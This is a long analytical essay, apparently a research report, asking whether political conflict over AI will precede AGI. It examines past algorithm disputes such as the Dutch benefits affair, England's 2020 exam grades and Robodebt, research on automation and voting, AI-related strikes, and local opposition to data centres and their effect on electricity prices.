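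The middling range is a judgement based on several pieces of evidence. Astra's wrong answers and need for supervision suggest that AGI in this sense had not arrived by September 2026. The Metaculus dates of 2028 and 2032 are rough guides, since neither question covers ordinary work and one requires a robot. The range starts in 2027 to allow for progress since those forecasts. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it belongs near the later end of the range, or beyond it, because the definition requires a system to outperform people and may include physical work.

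The dates forecast under the demanding definition of AGI are the least certain. They are medians, so half of the experts who gave the Forecasting Research Institute a date chose one earlier than 2050, and counting those who doubt that AGI will arrive this century would make the median later. Anyone who accepts that definition and takes Zvi's warning seriously should give some weight to every year from 2027 until well after 2050.

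## Disputes over narrow algorithms before 2023

Hardly anyone dates AGI earlier than the language models of 2023, so a dispute over an algorithm in 2018 or 2020 preceded AGI on almost any definition. Several of these disputes were large, and one ended with a national government resigning. They are the most direct evidence that political conflict over AI can precede AGI, as long as people were fighting over the algorithm and not just over the law or the office that used it.

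### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and later works out what they were entitled to. Low-income families can get up to 96% of the cost, so a family that loses its entitlement may have to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to help decide whose claims to check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. It learned from past claims that officials had found correct or incorrect. It then scored each new claim by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, some weighted more heavily than others. The more a claim resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The tax authority approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who did not learn why the score was high. The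 family's payments stopped while the official reviewed the claim.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty disagreed, reasonably, because applicants who were not Dutch citizens got a higher risk score for that reason.

This was a narrow system, and because it learned from examples it would probably count as AI under the European Union's definition. But most of the harm came from officials' decisions after the model had run. Officials could reclaim everything a family had received because of one missing signature. If they had labelled someone a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the family repay in instalments it could afford.

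A parliamentary committee traced this harshness mainly to the law. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) recounts that in 2004 the government's legal advisers recommended a clause for cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the tax authority to apply the rules mechanically, without exceptions. In 2013 the Ministry of Finance gave the authority €25 million for extra checks and expected it to recover that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments. Officials also stopped payments to all parents at a suspect childcare organisation before investigating any of them individually. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

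The committee's report brought down the cabinet in January 2021, although the committee had not investigated the algorithm. Parliament had left risk profiles that included nationality out of the committee's remit, and the data protection authority had examined them separately. A month later, someone interviewed by DutchNews.nl (2021) complained that the inquiry had asked who knew what and when, but that "we haven't really looked under the bonnet".

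The harsh treatment also started before the model. Members of parliament were already raising the case of parents at one childcare agency in 2010 and 2011. Officials did some of the worst profiling themselves. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The model probably widened the checks and steered them towards foreigners, but the same rules would have ruined many families without it. Amnesty called the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), listed the misuse of data among its six main findings and blamed all three branches of the state.

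The parents, their lawyers, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, organised to make the state withdraw its accusations and return the money. The parents' case fails the test for conflict over AI because it would be almost the same without the model, and for years they could not have known that the model existed. Amnesty's demands pass the test. It wanted the state to stop using self-learning algorithms for decisions with legal effects and to ban the use of nationality in risk scoring. But Amnesty published these demands nine months after the cabinet had resigned.

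A less famous Dutch dispute is better evidence because the opponents objected to the system itself. In February 2020, privacy groups and a trade union federation persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. However, no minister lost their job over it.

Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned over the benefits affair, won the election two months later and returned to office with the same four parties. The affair later helped produce a new party, which Omtzigt founded in 2023. It won 20 of the 150 seats, then lost them all in 2025. Omtzigt campaigned on good government and better legal protection for citizens, not on algorithms.

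Parts of the dispute continue. The data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" in how the government uses algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). By June 2026 people were arguing about who deserved compensation. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims.

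### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed schools and England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected the grades to be too generous, so it used a formula to set them. For each grade, the formula gave a school this share of pupils:

**share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)**

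Here *C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, *q* is the share predicted from the earlier exam results of this year's class, and *p* is the share predicted from those of past classes. The fraction of pupils with earlier results on record is *r*.

Suppose 10% of a school's pupils usually got an A in history. Based on pupils' earlier results, which are available for everyone, 14% of this year's class and 12% of past classes would be expected to get an A. The algorithm then gives an A to 12% of this year's class (10 + 14 − 12), which in a class of 25 means the three pupils the teacher ranked highest. The fourth gets a lower grade however good her work was, even if her teacher had given her an A.

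Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for very small classes, where past results were a poor guide. This helped private schools, which have more such classes.

Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported on results day, 13 August, that Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%. The Guardian put the number of teacher assessments at 700,000, so about 274,000 were lowered, including roughly 24,500 that fell by two grades or more. The share of A and A* grades was still the highest ever, so pupils as a group did well under the formula, but each pupil compared the result with the grade the teacher had submitted.

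People also argued about whether the formula was unfair to the poor. Schools Week reported in *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) that the share getting at least a C fell by 10.4 percentage points among the poorest pupils and 8.3 among the best-off. Ofqual replied in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, and that better-off pupils had lost more at the top grades. Both claims can be true because they concern different grades. Most protesters were probably reacting to the overall drop, which was much larger than the two-point gap between groups.

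Pupils marched in London and chanted obscenities about the algorithm, while others signed petitions and prepared legal challenges. They wanted their teachers' grades restored, a demand Scotland's ministers had already conceded. The UK government conceded it on 17 August, four days after results day, and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. The head of Ofqual resigned later that month, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

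This was an organised dispute, and the pupils' case depended on what the system did. It is doubtful whether the formula was AI. It estimated some of its numbers from past data, but people chose its form, and a clerk with enough time could have applied it by hand. The conflict ended almost as soon as the government gave way, because the formula no longer affected the pupils. In 2021, teachers set the grades.

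### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an even simpler rule. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the whole year. The government divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses his job and claims benefits until June. Averaging his income over the year makes it look as though he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when he earned nothing. The scheme would treat some of his benefits as an overpayment unless he could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

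From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages at most about A$4,300 each. Volunteers began collecting people's stories online in early 2017. Legal aid lawyers brought test cases, and a private firm brought a class action. They demanded that the government stop averaging incomes and cancel the debts. In 2020 the government settled the class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

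Robodebt came closer to electoral conflict than the other disputes. The Labor Party promised a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, and won the 2022 election. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the inquiry a key election commitment. The commission's livestream drew 686,161 viewers, according to Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). But voters in 2022 were also concerned about the cost of living and the climate, and it is hard to know how many votes Robodebt changed, if any.

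Robodebt was almost certainly not AI. Somebody decided to divide annual income by 26, and the computer applied that rule without inferring anything. Still, IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That makes Robodebt fair evidence of how people react to automated claims that they owe money. But a more capable system might have detected that a recipient had lost his job, and so avoided the false debt.

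### Face recognition and Project Maven

American campaigns against police face recognition are much better evidence, because the software was AI by any reasonable definition and the campaigners wanted to ban it. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. Civil liberties groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union had pressed for the ban, and a police union and a residents' group concerned about crime had opposed it. Oakland followed that summer and Boston in 2020, and by the end of 2021 more than a dozen cities had bans.

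San Francisco's police said they weren't using face recognition at the time, so the city had a conflict over AI before the technology had any noticeable effect there. Like de Garis's Terrans, the campaigners acted early, but they had already seen the software used elsewhere.

Bans on face recognition spread fastest after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when millions of people were protesting about policing. Opposition to the technology gained support from this older and bigger conflict, then lost support when priorities changed. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for some crimes in 2022. Members of Congress proposed a federal moratorium in 2020, but Congress never passed one.

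Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

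The Google employees' demand was certainly about AI. But they made it to their employer, so like the warehouse strike over shift software, it was not yet political conflict, even though the customer was a government. Their protest also affected Google more than the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Some of the organisers led a walkout over sexual harassment later in 2018, and other employees formed a union in 2021 that still exists but deals with working conditions in general.

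### How long the disputes took

The time from the first effects to an outcome ranged from days to years.

| Dispute | Start | Outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Results day, August 2020 | Government restores teachers' grades, August 2020 | 4 days |
| Project Maven | Google's role becomes public, March 2018 | Google decides not to renew, June 2018 | About 3 months |
| San Francisco's ban | Proposal, January 2019 | Ban passes, May 2019 | About 4 months |
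| Robodebt | Automated debt letters in large numbers, late 2016 | Government stops relying on averaging, November 2019 | About 3 years |
| Dutch benefits | Risk model and tougher checks, 2013 | Cabinet resigns, January 2021 | More than 7 years |

People took less time to mobilise than the lag in the last column, because they organise before they win. Robodebt's opponents organised within a few months of the letters. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families in 2017, and parliament took note only in 2018, when press coverage increased, according to the Georgetown Public Policy Review. So the lag there was four or five years, even on a generous count.

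The difference seems to come from what people could see. English pupils got their results on the same morning, and many already knew or could guess what their teachers had submitted. Dutch parents got their letters at different times, and the tax authority wouldn't tell them what they had done wrong when they asked, so each family could easily believe it was the only one.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a wider study, supports this explanation. It includes timelines for 40 campaigns against algorithms, including the one against SyRI. The owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, some within hours of someone discovering the harm and others only after years. Public awareness of the algorithm and how visible the criticism was were among the factors that mattered. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state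 could explain one recipient's cut. Getting rid of the algorithm took three years and a court ruling.

Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases in which somebody had already objected, so the 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Their sample leaves out algorithms that harmed people without drawing objections, and it includes hand-written rules as well as machine learning. The study still shows that such disputes were common and occurred in many countries, in fields from hiring to policing.

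The exam dispute best supports the view that political conflict will come before AGI. If a system hurts many people at once and they can tell what happened, they may organise within days, and even very fast progress towards AGI would leave time for that. But the government could settle the exam dispute with one decision, using grades it already had. A demand to stop building AGI would be much harder to grant, and there would be no event like results day to show many people at once that they had been harmed.

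### Why no movement followed

Several of these disputes meet the lowest threshold for political conflict. Those over face recognition and SyRI meet it most clearly, because the systems were AI and the demands were about them. Neither dispute depended on a general-purpose model. Electoral conflict appeared only around Robodebt, which was probably not AI. The Dutch cabinet's fall was a bigger political event than any city ban, but it is weaker evidence about AI.

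None of the disputes grew into a party or a mass movement about AI, partly because the authorities could usually give people what they wanted, or at least promise it. A pupil who gets her grade back has little in common with a Dutch parent waiting for compensation, and neither has much reason to join a campaign about drones. The groups that moved from one dispute to the next, such as Amnesty and the ACLU, were decades old and had many other concerns.

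Another reason is that few politicians wanted to defend the systems once their effects were known, so parties had little to divide over. Dutch members of parliament from several parties had helped to push the tough fraud policy, and they had good reason to join in condemning the results. Face recognition kept its defenders because the police thought it was useful, and it produced the longest-running conflict over the technology itself.

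These disputes suggest a difference between people who object because a system works badly and people who object because it works. The parents, pupils and welfare claimants were mostly angry about mistakes and unfair decisions, and better AI might make fewer of them. Many opponents of face recognition would have objected even to software that never misidentified anyone, because the police could then follow everybody. Google's employees were not asking for more accurate drones either. This second kind of objection becomes stronger as AI improves, so it is more likely to last until AGI is close. Before 2023, though, it influenced only city councils and one company, and far fewer people joined street protests over it than over policing.

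## Job loss as a cause of conflict

Most forecasts of unrest start with the people who lose their jobs as AI improves. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash against AI has not started. It cites a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

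Forecasts that job loss will cause conflict usually assume that AI displaces workers, the workers notice, they blame AI, they organise, and politicians respond. Even if each of these five steps were 80% likely once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be only about one in three (0.8⁵). But people can skip steps, as some unions did when they organised against machines that had not yet displaced anyone.

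### Robots and the radical right in Europe

The best evidence on how displacement affects votes comes from industrial robots, which have been spreading through factories since the early 1990s. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated each region's exposure from the industries it had before robots became common:

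**regional exposure = sum over industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry × new robots per worker in that industry nationally)**

If a tenth of a region's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers, the car industry would contribute one robot per thousand workers to the region's exposure.

Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may also behave differently in good times. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of a strong economy, the researchers predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in other countries. A boom in Lombardy, for example, can't easily explain why German and Swedish carmakers bought robots.

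Measuring individuals' exposure to automation was harder. If a man loses his job at a car plant and becomes a cleaner, his current job makes him seem safe from robots. The researchers therefore used each person's age, sex, education and region to predict the job they would probably have had in the early 1990s, and then estimated how easily a machine could do that job.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that people more exposed to industrial robot adoption were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, and globalisation. According to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th.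 That is a large difference, because average support for those parties in the sample was about 5%.

Left-wing parties did not gain votes from automation, and the mainstream left may have lost some. This is surprising, since workers at risk of automation tend to say in surveys that they want governments to reduce inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution had become less believable, and that automation had weakened the unions that used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. The radical right offered a vaguer promise to protect people from impersonal forces and restore an older way of life.

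### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, used a similar method to study Donald Trump's first victory. They tested whether the Republican share of the two-party vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 in counties where exposure to robots had increased more, using data from 3,108 counties. In their preferred estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share by 1.309 percentage points.

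They then calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less, and that she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if it had grown 95% less.

This result is fragile. In the 95% scenario, Clinton wins Pennsylvania, which she needs to win the election, by 0.01% of the vote. The size of the robot effect is also uncertain. A simpler comparison of counties within the same state gives 0.545 points instead of 1.309. With that figure, removing 95% of the growth in robots would still give Clinton Michigan, but Trump would keep the other two states and win. A third estimate, based on European robot adoption, is 6.758 points, but its margin of error is too wide for it to be of much use. Robots probably moved some votes towards Trump, but it is doubtful that they decided the election.

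Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign. He promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, and few voters would have understood this as a promise to restrict machines. His case to those voters would have been the same without any mention of robots, so by the test used for other disputes, this was not a conflict over automation. Most of the robots were not AI either. The European and American studies show that displacement can change elections, but this can happen without anyone arguing about the machines.

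### Who gets the blame

A 2016 survey asked American voters an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, used the same survey to find out what workers at risk of automation were angry about. She matched 2,652 people's descriptions of their jobs to estimates of how likely a computer was to take over each occupation.

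Workers at higher risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and free trade agreements. After Wu controlled for education, party, age and several other differences, the odds of a more hostile answer were about 1.6 times as high on immigration, and 1.4 times as high on trade, for workers certain to be automated as for those at no risk. The pattern also held among people whose work does not compete with imports, such as jobs that must be done in person. Trade was unlikely to threaten their jobs, though they may have been anxious for reasons unrelated to computers.

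Workers whose jobs had already been heavily automated were, if anything, more supportive of trade. Wu points out that these workers had kept their jobs. The survey could not easily identify people who had lost their jobs to automation, and a forecast of unrest is mostly about those people.

Politicians have good reasons to blame foreigners instead of machines. Wu notes that a border wall or a tariff sounds like a solution, whereas few voters would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) add that economic nationalists are divided about automation, because machines developed at home eliminate factory jobs but also make the country more self-sufficient. These nationalists are united against imports, so a populist who wants their votes will talk about imports.

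Many people seem to blame technology for being out of work when someone suggests it, but few seem to think of it themselves. A 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite gave unemployed Americans aged 25 to 54 a list of possible reasons they were not working. Of these, 35% said technology replacing jobs was a reason, slightly more than the 32% who blamed jobs going overseas.

Workers may blame AI for job losses more readily than they blamed factory robots, because they can more easily see it doing their work. The English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1813 knew which machines were ruining them. A translator can watch a chatbot do her work, while a robot in a distant factory is easy to overlook. Some employers also now tell staff that they are cutting jobs because of AI. This gives workers a reason to blame AI, whether it has replaced them or the company only wants to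 spend their salaries on it.

Whether displaced workers revolt depends on what other jobs they can get, as well as on whom they blame. Frey and colleagues point out that telephone operators and railway telegraphers lost their jobs to machines in the twentieth century without a comparable uprising, because most displaced workers could move into better-paid work. Between 1780 and 1840, by contrast, British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%, while people worked longer hours. Displaced office workers today would be much angrier if the only jobs left paid half as much as their old ones.

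### Telling people about automation

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether people blame foreigners for job loss because they don't know about automation. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that learning about workplace automation did not make people less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for automation. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger threat to jobs.

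Zhang and Anil Menon later ran an experiment that bears more directly on whether conflict will precede AGI. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a message saying that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. An earlier date generally did not make people more worried, and it did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. People who saw any of the messages were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies.

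This result weakens the case that the public will mobilise once it hears that AGI is close. If people reacted more strongly to a nearer date, their stronger reaction would partly make up for having less time to act. But reading a forecast in a survey is very different from watching colleagues lose their jobs, and participants may not have believed the earliest date.

Workers seem to respond more when they think their own jobs are at risk. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) reports an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Planning to join a union is easier than joining one, but such plans could lead to organised conflict.

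Studies also disagree about what worried workers want. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) finds that most people think new technology at work is good and few want to slow it down. Those who are worried do want to slow it down, but there is little evidence that they want more compensation for technological change. If many more people become worried, politicians may therefore find it hard to satisfy them with unemployment benefits.

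Using AI may not make people worry about losing their jobs. In *Rage Against the Machine*, people who received help from generative AI did not feel more at risk and came to view it more favourably, though they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. People who find a chatbot useful may not see it as a threat to their jobs until their employers see it as a replacement for them.

### Why politicians leave the issue alone

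*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether politicians could use AI to mobilise voters. It reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

The other participants read one of three versions of a statement from a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced version combined the two. The pessimistic version raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic version lowered it by 2.6 points.

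Getting people to act was harder. Participants could choose a petition on Change.org and then follow a link to sign it. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. The statements also tended to move people away from their previous views, which made opinion less polarised. These results make the issue a poor choice for a party that wants to excite its supporters and divide them from its opponents.

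The experiment took place before most people had experience of losing work to AI, so it doesn't show how they would react to mass unemployment. The policy analyst Anton Leicht told Pethokoukis (2025), in *The political economy of AI*, that large job losses could give Democrats a winning message against a Republican administration close to the technology industry, and that very restrictive rules might follow. His prediction is compatible with Battiston and colleagues' findings about 2024, because it concerns a year in which millions of people lose their jobs.

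### Strikes over machines that had not arrived

Unions have acted much earlier than voters. In May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike. They mainly wanted better pay but also asked for limits on AI, and the studios initially offered an annual meeting on technology instead. Actors joined the strike in July, partly because they feared that studios would scan them and use the scans instead of hiring them again. Few people in either group could have lost much work to generative AI by then.

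About 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, but talks about automation continued until January. Much of the equipment in dispute was conventional machinery rather than AI.

| Dispute | Strike | Terms won on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 148 days | Studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell writers if material they are given is AI-generated |
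| Hollywood actors, 2023 | 118 days | Studios need consent to make and use digital replicas and must pay for them; they must bargain with the union over synthetic performers who replace actors |
| Dockworkers, 2024–25 | 3 days | No fully automated equipment; partly automated equipment allowed, with job guarantees |
| Oakland city workers, 2026 | None; the union postponed a planned strike | The city must retrain or reassign workers whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them |

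These terms control how employers use machines but don't stop anyone from building better ones. A studio could follow its contract with writers in full while an AI company trained a model that writes better than they do.

The largest of the 2026 disputes was in South Korea. 24 Chasa's *Голяма стачка в Hyundai*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, says that more than 40,000 Hyundai workers stopped work at the company's three big plants, in the union's first full strike for ten years. They wanted higher pay, a later retirement age, and job guarantees as AI arrived. The strike was therefore partly over robots that Hyundai had not yet introduced. The company plans to start using Atlas, a humanoid robot that can lift 50 kilograms, at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, in 2028.

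City workers in Oakland, California, worried that AI would monitor them and misjudge their performance. They demanded advance notice of new systems and the right to bargain over their use. Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, a Greek report, says that 94.1% voted in October to authorise a strike, and that the city agreed to a three-year deal before the strike was due to begin on 5 November.

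During contract negotiations, clerical and technical workers at Yale University held their largest rally since 1983. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that the unions accused Yale of introducing a $150 million AI tool without the 90 days' notice their agreement required. A library assistant said that AI competed directly with her work. An assistant in the physics department said it wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work. Workers who saw AI as a competitor could therefore demand the same limits on it as workers who found it unreliable. The workers were also angry about the cost of living, so the size of the rally doesn't measure hostility to AI.

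Technology workers have also begun to organise. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 people at Meta signed a petition against the company's collection of their computer activity to train AI. Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, mainly to oppose military uses of AI. More than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for better severance pay and longer health cover. They said the company had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Their modest demands illustrate why unions prefer to act before layoffs, since people who have lost their jobs can't threaten to stop working.

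In most of these disputes, the workers made their demands to private employers, so the disputes were not political in the sense used here. Oakland is a borderline case because the employer is also a government. The campaign by public-sector workers in Florida and New York is a clearer example of a political dispute. Newmoney describes these workers as trying to stop Waymo and city authorities from introducing driverless vehicles. They want to influence what a government allows, and Waymo has the opposite aim, so the conflict meets the threshold for an organised dispute.

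Politicians sometimes respond to unions even when voters are not asking them to. In December 2024 Trump supported the dockworkers and said that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to American workers. This was a change from 2016, when he said little about technology. But he aimed much of his criticism at the foreign companies that use American ports, as Wu's account of blame would predict.

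### The evidence of job loss so far

By August 2026 the best-known evidence of displacement concerned people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University estimated that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of jobs that AI had destroyed. If employment rose by 10% in one group and fell by 11% in the other, the gap would be about 19%.

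Remote work could explain some of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI mostly involve computer work, and people can do many of them from home. A company whose experienced staff work remotely may find it harder to train beginners and so hire fewer of them, whether or not it uses AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely with jobs that are easy to do remotely but less exposed. If the gap is just as large in the second group, AI is probably not the main cause.

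Unemployment among graduates has not spiked either. This is compatible with the Stanford estimate, because graduates who can't find work as programmers may take worse jobs or stay in education rather than become unemployed. But there is therefore no large group of jobless graduates for a political movement to recruit. Bansal reports that technology companies have laid off almost 400,000 people since 2025, but only some of the companies blamed AI, and they may prefer that explanation to admitting they hired too many people.

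Fear of job loss has therefore mobilised some workers before anyone measured much job loss. The Stanford researchers first reported a gap in August 2025, more than two years after the writers went on strike. This supports the case that conflict will come before AGI, because workers can strike over the job losses they expect, even if slow adoption of AI delays those losses.

Most of the workers who acted early already had a union, an employer to bargain with and a contract about to expire. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the young people in the Stanford study mostly work in occupations where unions are rare. Someone a company never hired is in an even weaker position, because she has no job to strike from, no colleagues to organise with and no way to know whether the company would have hired her without AI. The people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest are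 therefore among the least able to organise through work. For job loss to cause electoral conflict before AGI, someone outside the workplace will probably have to organise them.

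## Opposition to data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Residents who object to one can organise more easily than graduates who can't find work, because they have neighbours with the same complaint, a council that can refuse the permit, and a date for the hearing. By November 2026, Americans in hundreds of places had organised against data centres, though it is less clear that they were fighting over AI.

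### How a building becomes a dispute

Many disputes begin when residents learn that officials have been negotiating in secret. Developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so people may first hear of a project when their council is about to approve it. In Ottawa, Kansas, a group called Ottawa United led the campaign against a data centre. Michael Lewis, a member, told the news service Stateline that commissioners had done everything "behind closed doors". Lewis is a local Democratic official who was running for the state legislature, and his allies against the data centre included his Republican opponent and the secretary of the county Republican Party.

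Tax breaks add to the resentment, because residents who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills find that they are also subsidising the company they blame. Ohio exempted data centres from sales tax in the 2010s to attract technology companies, and only three other states now have more data centres under development.

Some people who live near data centres object to the noise. A woman in Brazoria, Texas, told AFP that a 17-megawatt centre near her home was "like a freight train always coming at you", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Other people worry about water and farmland. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026) quotes a farmer in East Fishkill, New York, whose aquifer has run dry in the past, forcing him to truck in water. In June 2026 the town board passed a three-year moratorium, which pre-empted a proposed 1,000-megawatt centre.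 Like the opponents of face recognition in San Francisco, people there acted on effects they expected but had not yet experienced.

Some of the movement's organisers had already fought other kinds of polluters. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. It treats the conflict as part of a much older dispute over who has to live beside industry.

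### How data centres raise electricity prices

The best-documented complaint concerns the grid that PJM Interconnection runs for Ohio, twelve other states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks. The auctions are normally held three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand, and customers pay for them through their bills.

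A small rise in demand can be very expensive because all the plants receive the price of the last one needed. Suppose the grid needs 100 units of capacity and the last plant's price is $50 a unit, so the total cost is $5,000. If data centres raise the requirement to 105 units and the next plant's price is $100, every plant receives $100 a unit. The total cost is then $10,500, an increase of 110% for a 5% rise in demand.

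AFP reported that data centres had raised PJM's capacity costs by $9.3 billion "in a single year", an increase of 174%. The figures are right, but the description is misleading because they compare the actual cost of the 2025/26 auction with an estimate of what the same auction would have cost without the data centres' demand. They come from Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, whose *Market Monitor Report* (2025) gives $9,332,103,858 and 174.3%. Dividing $9.33 billion by 1.743 gives a cost of about $5.35 billion without the data centres. Adding the $9.33 billion increase gives $14.7 billion, which matches the total in PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024).

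The year-on-year rise was much larger. Anderson and Hale (2024) reported that the price in most of the region went from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, more than nine times as much. PJM attributed this to tighter supply and changes in market rules as well as higher demand. The monitor put more of the blame on data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, it said that auction prices would not have been so high without their growth.

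The $9.3 billion is about $139 for the year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. The effect on a household also depends on its utility. In *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, Maryland's consumer advocate expected many households to pay slightly more after the following auction but thought some customers in Baltimore might pay slightly less.

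People could also blame data centres too soon. Wholesale power on PJM's grid cost 36% more in the first five months of 2025 than a year earlier. The $9.3 billion can't explain that increase, because the charges from the record auction did not begin until June. About 94% of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which data centres may also have helped raise.

Later auctions gave residents another grievance, because customers were paying to reserve power for data centres that might never be built. Utility Dive reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for centres not yet built. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from such costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they could not keep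 this promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity in a separate auction.

### From planning meetings to state governments

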